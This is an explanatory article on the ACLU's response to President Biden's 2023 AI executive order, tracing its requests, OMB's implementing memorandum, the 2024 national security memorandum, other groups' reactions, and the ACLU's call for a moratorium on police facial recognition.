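# The ACLU's response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence

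## The executive order and what the ACLU asked for before it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, telling federal agencies how to develop, use and oversee artificial intelligence. The order covered subjects from biological weapons to visas for engineers, and a smaller part dealt with civil rights. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy organization that defends individual rights, had written to the White House that August to ask for binding protections. When the order came out, the ACLU welcomed its equity measures but objected to its gaps on policing, immigration and national security.

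An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal force only if it draws on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service guide. So a president can tell agencies how to use the powers they already have, but cannot write a new civil-rights statute. An order stays in effect after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone changes it. A later president can normally revoke it at once without consulting anybody. Richards gives the example of a rule requiring federal contractors to post notices about union membership. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

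The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, according to section 13(c) of its official text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A person whom an agency's software had treated unfairly would still need to sue under an existing law.

### The letter to Vice President Harris

The White House already had principles for AI, so the ACLU did not ask for new ones. In October 2022 the White House science office had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which contains five principles. The Office of Senator Markey lists them as safe and effective systems; protections against algorithmic discrimination; data privacy; notice and explanation; and human alternatives, consideration and fallback (roughly, access to a person instead of the machine, or after it has gone wrong). Axios'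 *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023) described the Blueprint as voluntary and legally unenforceable, and reported that industry groups disagreed over whether the coming order should make it binding on the federal government.

Vice President Kamala Harris met consumer, labor and civil-rights leaders in July 2023. She rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protecting people, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023). On 3 August, the ACLU addressed a letter to her titled *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023). The ACLU's national political director, Deirdre Schifeling, began the letter with harms in four areas.

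Landlords were relying on software that claims to predict who will be a good tenant from credit scores, legal records, rental history and data brokers' files. Citing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending and credit reporting, the ACLU said that errors and discrimination in these systems harm Black and Latine applicants most. Applicants often cannot find out why they were rejected. In a Connecticut case that the letter cites, the rejection notice gave no reason except the screening company's report.

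The ACLU's headline figure on hiring was that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use "AI or other automated systems" to screen candidates. Because the figure combines AI with other automation, it is better evidence that automated screening is common than that AI screening is. The more important point was that deleting race or gender from the data does not stop a system from discriminating, since it can use correlated traits as proxies.

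The evidence on policing was more concrete. Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found in 2019 that facial recognition produces more false matches for people of color, and the ACLU knew of at least five Black men whom police had wrongly arrested and jailed after a false match. In comments to the government in December 2023, the ACLU (2023) counted six Black people; by then the New York Times had reported the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant. These counts are small, but they include only the cases that came to light, and the ACLU did not say how many searches police had run. The letter also objected to predictive policing, software that forecasts crime from data such as arrest rates. If police have watched some neighborhoods more closely than others, both the arrest rates and the forecasts reflect that.

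On national security, the ACLU complained about secrecy and had no comparable list of victims. Intelligence agencies and the military were seeking to use AI in deciding whom to watch, whom to put on watchlists and even whom to kill, and the public knew almost nothing about the systems or any safeguards on them.

Schifeling's main demand was that the order make the Blueprint's principles binding wherever the federal government develops, buys, funds, uses or regulates AI. That meant consulting the people affected, testing for discrimination before and after a system goes into use, auditing systems independently, protecting privacy, notifying people, and giving them a way to contest a decision and a human fallback. Agencies would have to fix or shut down systems that failed. The ACLU wanted these requirements to cover law enforcement agencies, intelligence agencies and the private sector.

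The letter then named four powers that the executive branch could use to get there:

- Civil-rights enforcement. Agencies would draw up plans for pursuing discriminatory uses of AI under existing law. The ACLU pointed to the Justice Department's settlement with Meta over the targeting of housing advertisements. It also wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies manage money and technology, to rewrite its 2020 guidance on regulating AI.
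- Guidance and standards. Agencies would tell companies what the law already demanded of them and set standards for audits, notice and opt-outs. Companies would have to look for less discriminatory alternatives.
- Procurement and spending. OMB's forthcoming rules would require audits, impact assessments and a process for ending the use of a system. The same policies would reach state and local programs that run on federal money.
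- Research and transparency. Agencies would study and report on AI in both the public and private sectors, using powers such as the Federal Trade Commission's authority to examine companies' practices.

The list was fairly cautious, given what an executive order can do. Most of it asked agencies to use authority they already had under statute. A 2020 law, for example, already required OMB to set policy on how the government acquires and uses AI. The request about state and local programs was probably the most open to legal challenge. Richards describes a 2018 ruling in which a federal appeals court held that President Trump could not attach his own conditions to federal grants because Congress had not delegated that power. The ACLU limited its request to programs already subject to federal rules on civil rights, procurement and accountability, which would have made the request easier to defend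 but would not have guaranteed that a court would uphold it.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Rights, Tech Groups Call on Biden to Protect Public from Harms* (2023) announced a separate letter that week from nine organizations, not including the ACLU. They also wanted the Blueprint made binding. Democrats in Congress made a similar request in October.

### What Biden ordered

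Biden's order used mandatory language ("shall") for officials in his own departments but only "encouraged" independent regulators, which Congress set up with some independence from the president. Section 3(a) of the White House text excludes these regulators from its definition of "agency". They include the Federal Trade Commission and the CFPB, two of the regulators best placed to act on the private-sector harms in the ACLU's letter.

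Section 10.1 comes closest to the ACLU's main demand. It gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance on the government's own use of AI, and that guidance had to specify "required minimum risk-management practices" for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Biden named six, drawn from the Blueprint and from NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk:

- public consultation
- checks on data quality
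- assessing and reducing discrimination
- notice that AI is in use
- continuous monitoring
- human consideration and remedies for people whom a decision harms

OMB also had to name uses of AI that it would presume to affect rights or safety, and each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer.

Much of the Blueprint therefore became mandatory for federal agencies, or was about to. But OMB had to include the six practices only "where appropriate", and the guidance as a whole only had to go as far as was appropriate and lawful. Data privacy, one of the Blueprint's five principles, is missing from the six practices. In section 9, Biden told OMB to review agencies' purchases of personal data and to ask the public how to improve privacy assessments, but neither step limits what an agency may do with the data. For AI that agencies buy, he asked OMB for recommendations on applying the minimum practices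 and for an initial way to bring contracts into line with the guidance.

Section 10.1(i) then excludes AI that is part of a national security system, meaning a government information system that federal law sets apart because it serves intelligence, military or similar functions. Section 4.8 covers those uses separately. It gave White House officials 270 days to send the president a proposed National Security Memorandum, which had to direct risk-management practices for uses that may affect the rights or safety of "United States persons" and, in some contexts, of others. This section also used the word "shall", but it required only a proposal, and Biden did not name any practices that the memorandum had to contain, although he had done so for OMB.

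On criminal justice, section 7.1 mostly required meetings and a report. The Attorney General had a year to send the president a report on AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance, crime forecasting, prison management and forensic analysis. The report had to recommend safeguards and "appropriate use limits", and identify where AI could make law enforcement more efficient. The Attorney General also had to support other agencies in enforcing existing civil-rights law and arrange a meeting of the heads of federal civil-rights offices within 90 days. None of these requirements stopped a police department from using any particular tool. Federal law enforcement agencies were in a different position from local police because nothing in section 10.1 exempted them from OMB's minimum practices.

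Section 7.2, on public benefits, requires agencies to use their civil-rights offices to prevent and address unlawful discrimination by AI in federal programs. This requirement does not apply to their civil or criminal enforcement authorities. The Department of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan on how states and localities use automated systems in the benefits it administers, covering topics such as notice to recipients, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human reviewer. The Department of Agriculture had the same time to issue guidance for its own benefit programs.

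This part of the order has no subsection on immigration enforcement. The order does cover immigration at length in section 5.1, which aims to attract AI talent from abroad. The ACLU's letter had mentioned immigration only once, in a list of other areas where AI does harm.

Section 7.3 covers the wider economy. It gave the Labor Department a year to publish guidance on nondiscrimination in hiring with AI, but only for federal contractors. The Department of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on tenant screening within 180 days, while the CFPB "is encouraged to". The wording is weaker still for mortgage and credit models. Biden encouraged the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to *consider* requiring the companies they regulate to check their models for bias. Section 8(a) likewise encourages independent regulators in general to consider new rules against fraud, discrimination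 and threats to privacy.

| What the ACLU asked for | What the order provides | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blueprint principles binding on federal agencies | 10.1(b): OMB shall issue guidance with required minimum practices | Granted in large part; details left to OMB, and privacy not on the list |
| Openness about government AI | 10.1(e): OMB shall issue yearly instructions for publishing agencies' AI uses | Granted for federal agencies |
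| The same safeguards for police | 7.1(b): Attorney General shall report within 365 days | A report, though 10.1 also reaches federal law enforcement |
| The same safeguards for intelligence agencies | 10.1(i) excludes national security systems; 4.8: officials shall propose a separate memorandum | Left out of OMB's rules and postponed |
| Civil-rights enforcement plans | 7.1(a): Attorney General shall coordinate and support enforcement | Coordination, with no duty to write plans |
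| Standards for housing and hiring | 7.3: Housing and Labor departments shall issue guidance; CFPB "encouraged to" | Guidance; on hiring, for federal contractors only |
| Safeguards in federally funded state and local programs | 7.2(b): Health department shall publish a plan; Agriculture shall issue guidance | A plan and guidance, for benefits only |
| Blueprint principles across the private sector | 8(a): independent regulators "encouraged" to consider acting | Left out |
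| New version of OMB's 2020 guidance on regulating AI | Nothing in sections 4.8, 7, 8(a) or 10.1 | Left out |

### The draft memorandum

Since the most binding part of the order was an instruction to OMB, what the ACLU had won depended on what OMB wrote. OMB published a draft memorandum with its proposed rules on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing. *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) set a deadline of 5 December for public responses. OMB issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) (M-24-10), on 28 March 2024, the last day the order allowed.

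The strictest duties in the draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* by OMB's director, Young (2023), apply to "rights-impacting AI". Young defined this as AI whose output serves as a basis for a decision or action with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, equal opportunities, or access to critical services such as healthcare and government benefits. Young proposed that agencies presume certain uses meet the definition, including tenant screening, pre-employment screening, facial matching and crime forecasting. These uses cover three of the four areas in the ACLU's letter. The draft excludes the fourth, national security, when the AI is part of a national security system.

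## What the ACLU welcomed and faulted in October 2023, and how others judged the order

The ACLU issued a statement the day Biden signed the order and listed the statement under racial justice in its *Press Releases*. The first lines describe an order on "safe and equitable" AI that builds on principles the administration had already set out. Reporters that week quoted more specific judgments from ReNika Moore, who directs the ACLU's racial justice program, and Cody Venzke, a senior policy counsel there.

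Moore attended the signing. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, that the ACLU was among the groups that had met with the White House. Moore said the aim was to hold technology companies and their billionaire owners accountable, so that algorithms would "work for all of us and not just a few". This remark describes what the ACLU wanted and doesn't evaluate the order's text.

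In CNBC's *Biden’s AI order didn’t go far enough to address fairness* (2023), Venzke called the order an "important next step" in putting equity, civil rights and civil liberties at the center of national AI policy. He also said the ACLU had "deep concerns" about the sections on national security and law enforcement. The organization was particularly worried about Biden's instruction to identify areas where AI can "enhance law enforcement efficiency and accuracy". The Attorney General had to recommend safeguards and limits in the same report, so the Justice Department would be looking for both new police uses of AI and reasons to restrict them.

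Venzke thought this was part of a wider tendency. Much of the order rests on the idea that AI can improve government, and he feared that officials would not ask whether a particular public service should use an algorithm at all. If they did decide to use one, he first wanted "robust audits for discrimination" and evidence that the system was safe and worked as intended. His concern goes further than a call for more safeguards, since an agency could carefully test and monitor a system it had no good reason to buy.

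Neither Moore nor Venzke mentioned immigration in these remarks. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official who had helped write the administration's AI principles, said that law enforcement's use of AI, including at US borders, had been one of the biggest challenges inside the federal government, according to Boak and O'Brien. So the thin provisions on policing were probably not an oversight.

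### Why guidance was not enough for the ACLU

The equity measures matter most to people who cannot see why a system turned them down. The rejected tenant in the ACLU's August letter learned only that a screening company had produced a report. In hiring, people can be excluded before they apply. At a later ACLU panel covered by News From The States, Moore said the ACLU often sees AI in the early stages of hiring, such as targeting job advertisements and screening candidates. She said these systems are "built on prior human decisions that show real evidence of discrimination". An employer that trains software on its past hires may get software that prefers people who resemble them. People who never saw the advertisement have no rejection to challenge, so individual lawsuits will miss many of these cases, and someone with access to the system has to test it to find them.

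When a state program wrongly cuts off someone's public benefits, that person usually can't get the same help elsewhere. This is a good reason to welcome an order that makes federal agencies look at how states automate benefits decisions, even if the first result is only a plan.

Grande (2023), in *What To Know About The White House's Sweeping AI Directive*, reported for the legal news service Law360 that the housing department's guidance was to explain how tenant screening and targeted advertising can break existing law. That would make it harder for a landlord to plead ignorance. But a landlord who ignores the guidance has not broken a new rule, and the tenant still has to discover that software was involved and prove that it discriminated. The Attorney General's report would bind even fewer people, since its recommendations would have no effect until somebody adopted them. An enforceable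 limit specifies in advance what an agency or a company may not do, and gives a regulator, a court or the injured person some way to stop it.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, raised the same problem the day after the signing, saying that the order fell short on redress, according to CNBC. Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises* asked what recourse people would have against discriminatory systems, and concluded that Congress would have to give agencies direction. This criticism is slightly overstated for decisions by federal agencies, because Biden told OMB to require remedies for people harmed by those decisions. It is much more convincing for landlords, lenders and employers, whom OMB's rules would not cover.

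Defenders of the order usually point to the limits of presidential power. Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, praised the administration for acting "within the full range of its authority", in a collection of favorable reactions that the White House (2023) published the day after the signing. This defense is a fair answer to people who wanted Biden to regulate every landlord, but a weak answer to the ACLU on national security, because the intelligence agencies and the military already take orders from the president.

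Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, called OMB's draft practices "fairly robust" in Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), but said the exceptions for national security and intelligence created "huge loopholes". She accepted that national security work might need some changes to the procedures, but said Biden could still have declared that the order's principles applied there and left the specifics for later. Bishop Garrison of George Mason University's National Security Institute thought the White House should have released the national security guidance with the domestic guidance, or even before it, and redacted only the most sensitive parts.

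### Praise, reservations and calls for a ban

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonprofit founded in 1963 at President Kennedy's request, came closest to the ACLU's view. It had also asked for executive action to implement the Blueprint, and it welcomed the order's "needed guardrails" in housing, labor, healthcare and government benefits. But it said that although Biden had told agencies to assess how the criminal justice system uses AI, he had not done enough about harmful uses such as discriminatory facial recognition.

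The White House collection quoted the committee's president, Damon Hewitt, calling the order "a critical step" but left out his reservation that protections must also cover law enforcement. The collection does not include the ACLU, but little can be inferred from that, since it also omits the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose response was warmer than the ACLU's or the committee's.

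EPIC (2023) called the order "landmark" and raised no objection about policing or national security. The best explanation is that EPIC works mainly on privacy, and Biden had offered a review of the personal data that agencies buy from brokers and support for techniques that protect privacy. Some of the enthusiasm might also have come from working from a fact sheet that the White House had released that morning, but EPIC's *White House Publishes Wide-Ranging AI Executive Order* (2023) repeated the praise the next day. It added that OMB's coming memo would decide the details of how government use of AI changed.

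EPIC was also optimistic about procurement. Federal agencies buy AI from private companies, and federal grants help police departments, schools and benefits agencies buy it too, so EPIC argued that strong purchasing rules could set standards for private developers without a new law. The ACLU had wanted something similar from federal spending, though Biden's order left most procurement details for later.

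Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, was much less impressed. Its campaigns and managing director, Caitlin Seeley George, saw a "gaping hole" where rules for law enforcement should have been. Fight for the Future (2023) complained that, on police use of discriminatory AI, the order mainly required agencies to produce reports, which are "miles away" from the specific directives the group wanted. Seeley George said the order could help a great deal if agencies used all their powers. If they did the bare minimum, she said, it would be "toothless", and people would go on losing homes and jobs to biased systems for another year.

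Her description fits the order's section on criminal justice but not federal law enforcement, which OMB's required practices would also cover. Her criticism holds up well for city and county police, who make up most of American law enforcement.

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy and civil rights organization, gave the harshest verdict of any advocacy group. Its director, Albert Fox Cahn, said the worst forms of AI, such as facial recognition, "don't need guidelines, they need a complete ban". S.T.O.P. (2023) asked for an immediate moratorium on the most harmful uses and dismissed many White House proposals as "regulatory theater" that would keep abusive products on sale.

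Cahn's other proposal concerned the burden of proof in lawsuits. Normally the person who sues has to prove every part of the case, which is very hard when nobody outside the company can see how the software works. S.T.O.P. wanted American lawmakers to copy a European approach in which courts would presume that many AI systems had caused the alleged harm and operated unlawfully, unless the defendant showed otherwise. It described this as new EU law, but the briefing it linked to dealt with a directive still in the legislative process. Such a rule would help the Connecticut tenant more than most of what Biden ordered, but it would require legislation because a president cannot change the burden of proof in private lawsuits.

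### The industry's objection

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok, thought Biden had done far too much. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, called the order a "back-door regulatory scheme" for the wider economy in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*. He said many regulations already govern AI and Biden should have examined how to apply them. He argued that new rules would keep new companies out of the market and make investment in AI depend on "government bureaucrats".

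This criticism is weak when applied to the civil-rights provisions, which mostly tell agencies to do what Szabo recommended and work out how existing law on housing, hiring and benefits applies to AI. It makes more sense against a part of the order that doesn't concern tenant screening or predictive policing, where Biden used the Defense Production Act to make leading developers share safety test results with the government. Andrew Ng, who cofounded Google Brain, told CNBC that he was "quite concerned" about reporting requirements for models over a certain size, and that exaggerated fears could lead to rules that "crush open source". The investor Nathan Benaich called the computing threshold a "flawed and potentially distorting measure" that indicates little about safety and would favor established companies.

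NetChoice did not speak for the whole industry. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) noted that Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to trade groups that had welcomed the order. The White House quoted the US Chamber of Commerce's approval of the order's priorities on attracting workers and speeding up standards, but FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* listed the Chamber among three associations with significant concerns.

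Grande reported a more careful objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer thought Biden had taken an "everything-and-the-kitchen-sink approach" and left agencies to work out the details, without making clear how far they could stretch their authority under existing statutes. Civil-rights groups had reason to worry about this too, because courts could strike down protections that exceeded an agency's authority.

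### Where the groups disagreed

The advocates disagreed most over whether testing can make a harmful system acceptable. Venzke wanted systems audited before agencies used them, and the ACLU's August letter had asked agencies to fix or shut down any that failed. Cahn thought companies and agencies could easily game audits. Fight for the Future objected to some uses however well the software performed. It wanted no AI decision-making in hiring, firing, identifying suspects, sentencing, parole, probation, pretrial detention or military action, arguing that there is no "best" way to automate decisions with such serious consequences.

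One objection to facial recognition is that the software misidentifies Black people more often. Better software could fix that, and audits would show whether it had. Another objection is that police can use it to follow people around a city, a problem that better software makes worse. The ACLU's public remarks in October left room for both concerns. Asking whether to deploy a system at all, as Venzke did, can lead to a ban, but it still means deciding one system at a time.

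Commentators disagreed less about whether Congress should act. In a statement that CNBC quoted, Maya Wiley, who leads The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, called the order "a real step forward" but said it must not be "the only step". The group's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* (2023) contrasted the speed of AI with the "glacial pace of government oversight". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, whom Grande quoted, said that White House measures were "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, also said Congress had to build on the order. Paul Barrett of New York University wrote in Just Security that an executive order is reversible and lacks the reach and "enforcement teeth" of a good statute. By early 2025 Akselrod and Venzke were describing Biden's safeguards as "fledgling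 protections" that President Trump was about to roll back completely.

But the advocates wanted different laws. EPIC asked for a comprehensive privacy statute because, without one, nothing would meaningfully limit how companies collect data for AI. The digital rights group Access Now welcomed the order in *White House Executive Order on AI*, but wanted Congress to write the order's principles into law and prohibit some kinds of biometric recognition. S.T.O.P. wanted to change the burden of proof in court. None of these laws was close to passing. Schumer told reporters at the White House that AI was "about the hardest thing" he had tried to legislate on, according to Axios. Even the work Biden had already ordered needed money, and Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI or falls short* (2023) reported a week later that funding was still unresolved.

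Critics who thought the order did too much and those who thought it did too little were often talking about different parts of it. The order could burden developers of large models with reporting and still leave a local police department free to use whatever AI it liked. But the two sides directly disagreed about the private sector. The ACLU had asked for the Blueprint's principles to bind companies as well as agencies, while NetChoice thought companies already had enough rules.

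## Which agencies and systems the safeguards should cover

The ACLU sent OMB its comments on the draft memorandum on 5 December 2023. The ACLU's *Request for Comments* (2023) begins with which agencies and systems would have to follow the minimum practices. OMB received 208 submissions and replied by topic, without naming the commenters, in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It published this reply alongside the final memorandum on 28 March 2024.

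The ACLU asked OMB to keep the draft's definition of "agency", which came from a statute and covers nearly the whole executive branch. OMB kept it, so independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden's order had left out, had to follow the rules for any AI they used themselves. The ACLU's other requests would have widened the draft's coverage, and OMB rejected most of them.

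### National security systems and intelligence agencies

The draft excluded every agency's national security systems, but it gave intelligence agencies a wider exemption. They did not have to follow the minimum practices for any of their AI, or compile a use case inventory, the yearly list of an agency's AI uses. The Defense Department did not have to compile an inventory either, but the minimum practices applied to its AI outside national security systems. The intelligence agencies include the CIA, the National Security Agency, and the intelligence branches of the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which work inside the United States. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* called this "two-tiered approach" a mistake.

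The ACLU asked OMB to extend the safeguards to national security systems that affect people in the United States. Under its proposal, agencies could adjust the rules only for particular uses, where national security strictly required it and someone outside the agency could check. Intelligence agencies would also compile inventories, and reviewers would decide what to declassify. OMB had written in the draft that other policies already governed national security systems, which the ACLU called "a significant overstatement". The intelligence agencies' ethics principles were six general guidelines, and the Defense Department's new toolkit for responsible AI was voluntary. Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the ACLU's National Security Project, raised the issue with the Senate the next day. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) urged senators to make nondiscrimination, equal protection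 and due process central to the government's AI, including in intelligence and defense.

The ACLU also argued that, even if the order restricted OMB, OMB could still apply the minimum practices to intelligence and defense agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. Biden's exemption covered those systems, not the agencies themselves. The Advancing American AI Act, a 2022 law on agencies' use of AI, excludes intelligence agencies from its own provisions, but the ACLU found nothing in it that expressly exempted them from the minimum practices. The Act's exclusion for defense agencies covers only inventories.

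OMB said it kept the exemptions because Section 10.1(i) of the order barred it from covering national security systems, and because the authority in the Advancing American AI Act does not extend to the intelligence agencies.

OMB could not grant the ACLU's main request because it could not overrule the president, whose order ruled the request out in section 10.1(i). That section did not prevent OMB from granting the fallback request, which accepted the exclusion of national security systems and concerned all other systems. For example, section 10.1(i) does not apply to AI that an intelligence agency uses to screen job applicants if the personnel system it runs on does not meet the legal definition of a national security system.

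The Act is better support, but it is not enough. A law that gives OMB no power over the CIA does not stop OMB from using power it has under another law. OMB named two other sources of power in the same document, when a commenter doubted that it could order agencies to stop using AI that broke the rules. One was the AI in Government Act of 2020, which uses the same broad definition of "agency" as the memorandum. The other was OMB's much older authority to set binding policy on information technology across the government. OMB did not explain why neither would work for an intelligence agency's ordinary systems. It presented the exclusion as a legal limit, but the White House may have preferred to deal with the intelligence agencies all at once in the separate memorandum that section 4.8 of the order called for, which would have been a reasonable policy choice.

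The ACLU also asked OMB to have every agency identify the AI it considered part of a national security system and explain why, because an agency might use the label to shield ordinary police or immigration work. The request would have been easy for OMB to grant. OMB replied that federal law limits the grounds for the label and that any system carrying it must meet stringent cybersecurity rules. Those rules probably do discourage agencies from using the label casually, but they don't help anyone outside the government find out whether an agency has applied it to, say, a system for screening travelers.

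### The national security memorandum of October 2024

The separate rules came almost a year after the order, in the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* of 24 October 2024. A companion framework listed prohibited uses of AI and "high-impact" uses that needed extra safeguards.

The framework was broader than the ACLU had reason to expect. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center explained in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* that the high-impact uses included watchlisting and decisions on asylum and refugee status. They also included uses that OMB presumed to affect rights, such as facial recognition, when they took place in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration. The safeguards resembled OMB's but added a duty to check the quality of the data behind a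 tool.

Toomey acknowledged some of this in the same collection. He approved of the requirement to assess systems for bias and of the ban on letting AI make "final determinations" about a person's immigration status. But he thought the bans were too narrow. For example, agencies could not use AI to target someone "solely" for exercising First Amendment rights, so an agency that could point to any second reason, however vague, could still do so. Patel made the same criticism.

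Toomey's larger complaint was that agencies would check themselves. ABC News' *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise* quoted the ACLU's objection that they could "police themselves". Neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Nor did either provide for notice or redress, although OMB's rules for other agencies included both. Toomey accepted that secrecy might affect the content and timing of a notice, but not that it removed the need for one.

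This last criticism is the most convincing. An agency can test a watchlisting tool for bias and still list the wrong person. That person may be the only one with the facts to correct the mistake, but if the agency tells them nothing, their only protection is the testing.

Ashley Deeks, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, gave the administration "significant credit" in Just Security but noted that agencies had no duty to report to Congress. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute worried that the limits could be too strict. He wrote that China would not respect American limits, so officials should keep reviewing the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses to make sure they did not rule out valuable ones. His argument is about how many uses to restrict, so an agency could accept it and still let an outside body inspect the uses that remain.

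Patel also pointed out that the public could not tell which programs came under OMB's rules and which came under the national security rules. The disclosure the ACLU had requested in December 2023 would have provided much of that information.

President Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026. He directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Congress had already required by law that the intelligence agencies have Chief AI Officers and that the performance of their AI be tracked, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). Neither of these management duties gives people notice or a way to appeal.

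### Police and immigration agencies

The draft's definition of "agency" already included federal police and immigration agencies, but the ACLU wanted OMB to say so explicitly because it had found language that those agencies might exploit. In a footnote on inventories, OMB told agencies to publish their uses of AI only as far as was practicable and consistent with protecting certain information, including "sensitive law enforcement" information, which the footnote did not define. Another footnote allowed delayed notice to people involved in law enforcement proceedings. The ACLU feared these exceptions would end up "swallowing the rule".

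An agency that uses the exception to leave a tool such as facial recognition off its public inventory must still follow the minimum practices, including testing and monitoring the tool. But the order gives nobody a right to sue, so public attention is one of the few things that would make a reluctant agency comply, and people can't ask about a tool they don't know exists.

The ACLU's evidence suggested that some agencies would be reluctant to adopt safeguards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reviewed the use of facial recognition at seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice Department and DHS. The ACLU reported that all seven initially used it without requiring staff training, and that four had no specific policy on civil rights and civil liberties. In a later filing, the ACLU quoted GAO as saying that one of the seven, Homeland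 Security Investigations, required training before use between October 2019 and March 2022. The two statements can both be true if that agency introduced the requirement after it started using the technology. It is safer to say that six of the seven had no training requirement during that period.

The ACLU's immigration example was an algorithm that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since 2012 to help decide whether to detain people while it tried to deport them. The ACLU cited research by Robert Koulish, who found that in cases where ICE had broad discretion to detain or release people, the tool rated 94.6 percent of them a high or medium flight risk and 62.1 percent a high or medium risk to public safety. These figures don't show how many people were detained or how many would have absconded. But because the tool rated only about one person in twenty a low flight risk,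 it gave officers very little help in choosing whom to release. Koulish and a coauthor later concluded that the tool had become a way of imposing detention in nearly all cases, although ICE had originally meant it to encourage alternatives.

OMB refused to tighten the rules on inventories. It said that existing laws and policies already limit what agencies may publish, including sensitive law enforcement information, and that stricter requirements could cause conflict or confusion. But it did make several helpful changes.

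The final memorandum clarifies that AI is in scope when an agency uses it to carry out an enforcement action, and out of scope only when the agency is investigating the AI itself. OMB also told agencies to publish yearly totals for uses they did not list individually, including how many affected rights or safety and whether those uses followed the minimum practices. The draft had required such totals only from the Defense Department, which would have reported them to OMB. The published totals would at least show how many uses an agency left off its list, but not what those tools did.

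OMB also expanded the list of uses it presumed to affect rights. The new entry covers biometric identification of suspects, known criminals, missing people and victims, and any system that scans a public place to pick individuals out of a crowd. The draft had already included facial recognition by law enforcement, so the main gain was coverage of other biometrics and other settings. OMB also added a recommendation that agencies buying such systems check their accuracy.

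One commenter asked OMB to protect everyone in the country regardless of immigration status. OMB answered that it had deliberately not defined the rules' scope by who was affected, because they govern what agencies do. The rules therefore covered asylum seekers and citizens equally.

### Facial recognition and crime prediction

The ACLU soon had a chance to ask for much more. In Executive Order 14074, a 2022 order on policing, Biden had told the Justice Department and DHS to study police use of biometrics and predictive algorithms. The ACLU drafted a response with a law clinic at New York University, as the students Park and Trivedi described in *ACLU to the DOJ and DHS*, and submitted it on 19 January 2024.

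The ACLU's *Request for Comment on Law Enforcement Agencies’ Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls for a moratorium on facial recognition by federal law enforcement, and for barring state and local governments from buying it with federal money. Venzke's remarks the previous October had left open whether better testing could make the technology acceptable. The 2024 document leaves much less room for that possibility, describing facial recognition as "dangerous both when it fails and when it functions". The ACLU had been calling for a moratorium since 2018. Its comments to OMB addressed the safeguards agencies should follow while they kept using such systems.

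Much of the January document explains how a bad match leads to an arrest. The software returns a list of similar faces, and someone has to choose one as the suspect. Michigan's state police had set theirs to return 243 faces for every search, however poor the resemblance. Detectives then often put the chosen face in a photo lineup with five others. The software returned that face because it resembles the culprit's, so a witness is likely to pick it too, which seems to confirm the match.

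This happened in all three of Detroit's known wrongful arrests. In one, the software matched the suspect to an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams. His current photo was in the same database but was not among the 243 results, and police did not mention this when they asked for a warrant.

Police usually say that a facial recognition match is only a lead, but a New Jersey detective used one to get a warrant for Nijeer Parks's arrest. The detective had already filled out a form with a warning in capitals that a match was not probable cause for an arrest. Parks spent 10 days in jail for a crime he had not committed.

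The ACLU also argued that accuracy scores can mislead. One algorithm found the right person more than 98 percent of the time in some government tests, but in others it falsely matched Black men over three times as often as white men. Such tests also don't measure what detectives do with the list of possible matches. This is a good argument against relying on a single score, but it supports a full moratorium less clearly, because a department could ban lineups based on a match and require independent evidence first. The ACLU answered that police had "repeatedly proved unable or unwilling" to investigate properly. Its other argument for a moratorium, the risk of surveillance, applies even when the matches are accurate.

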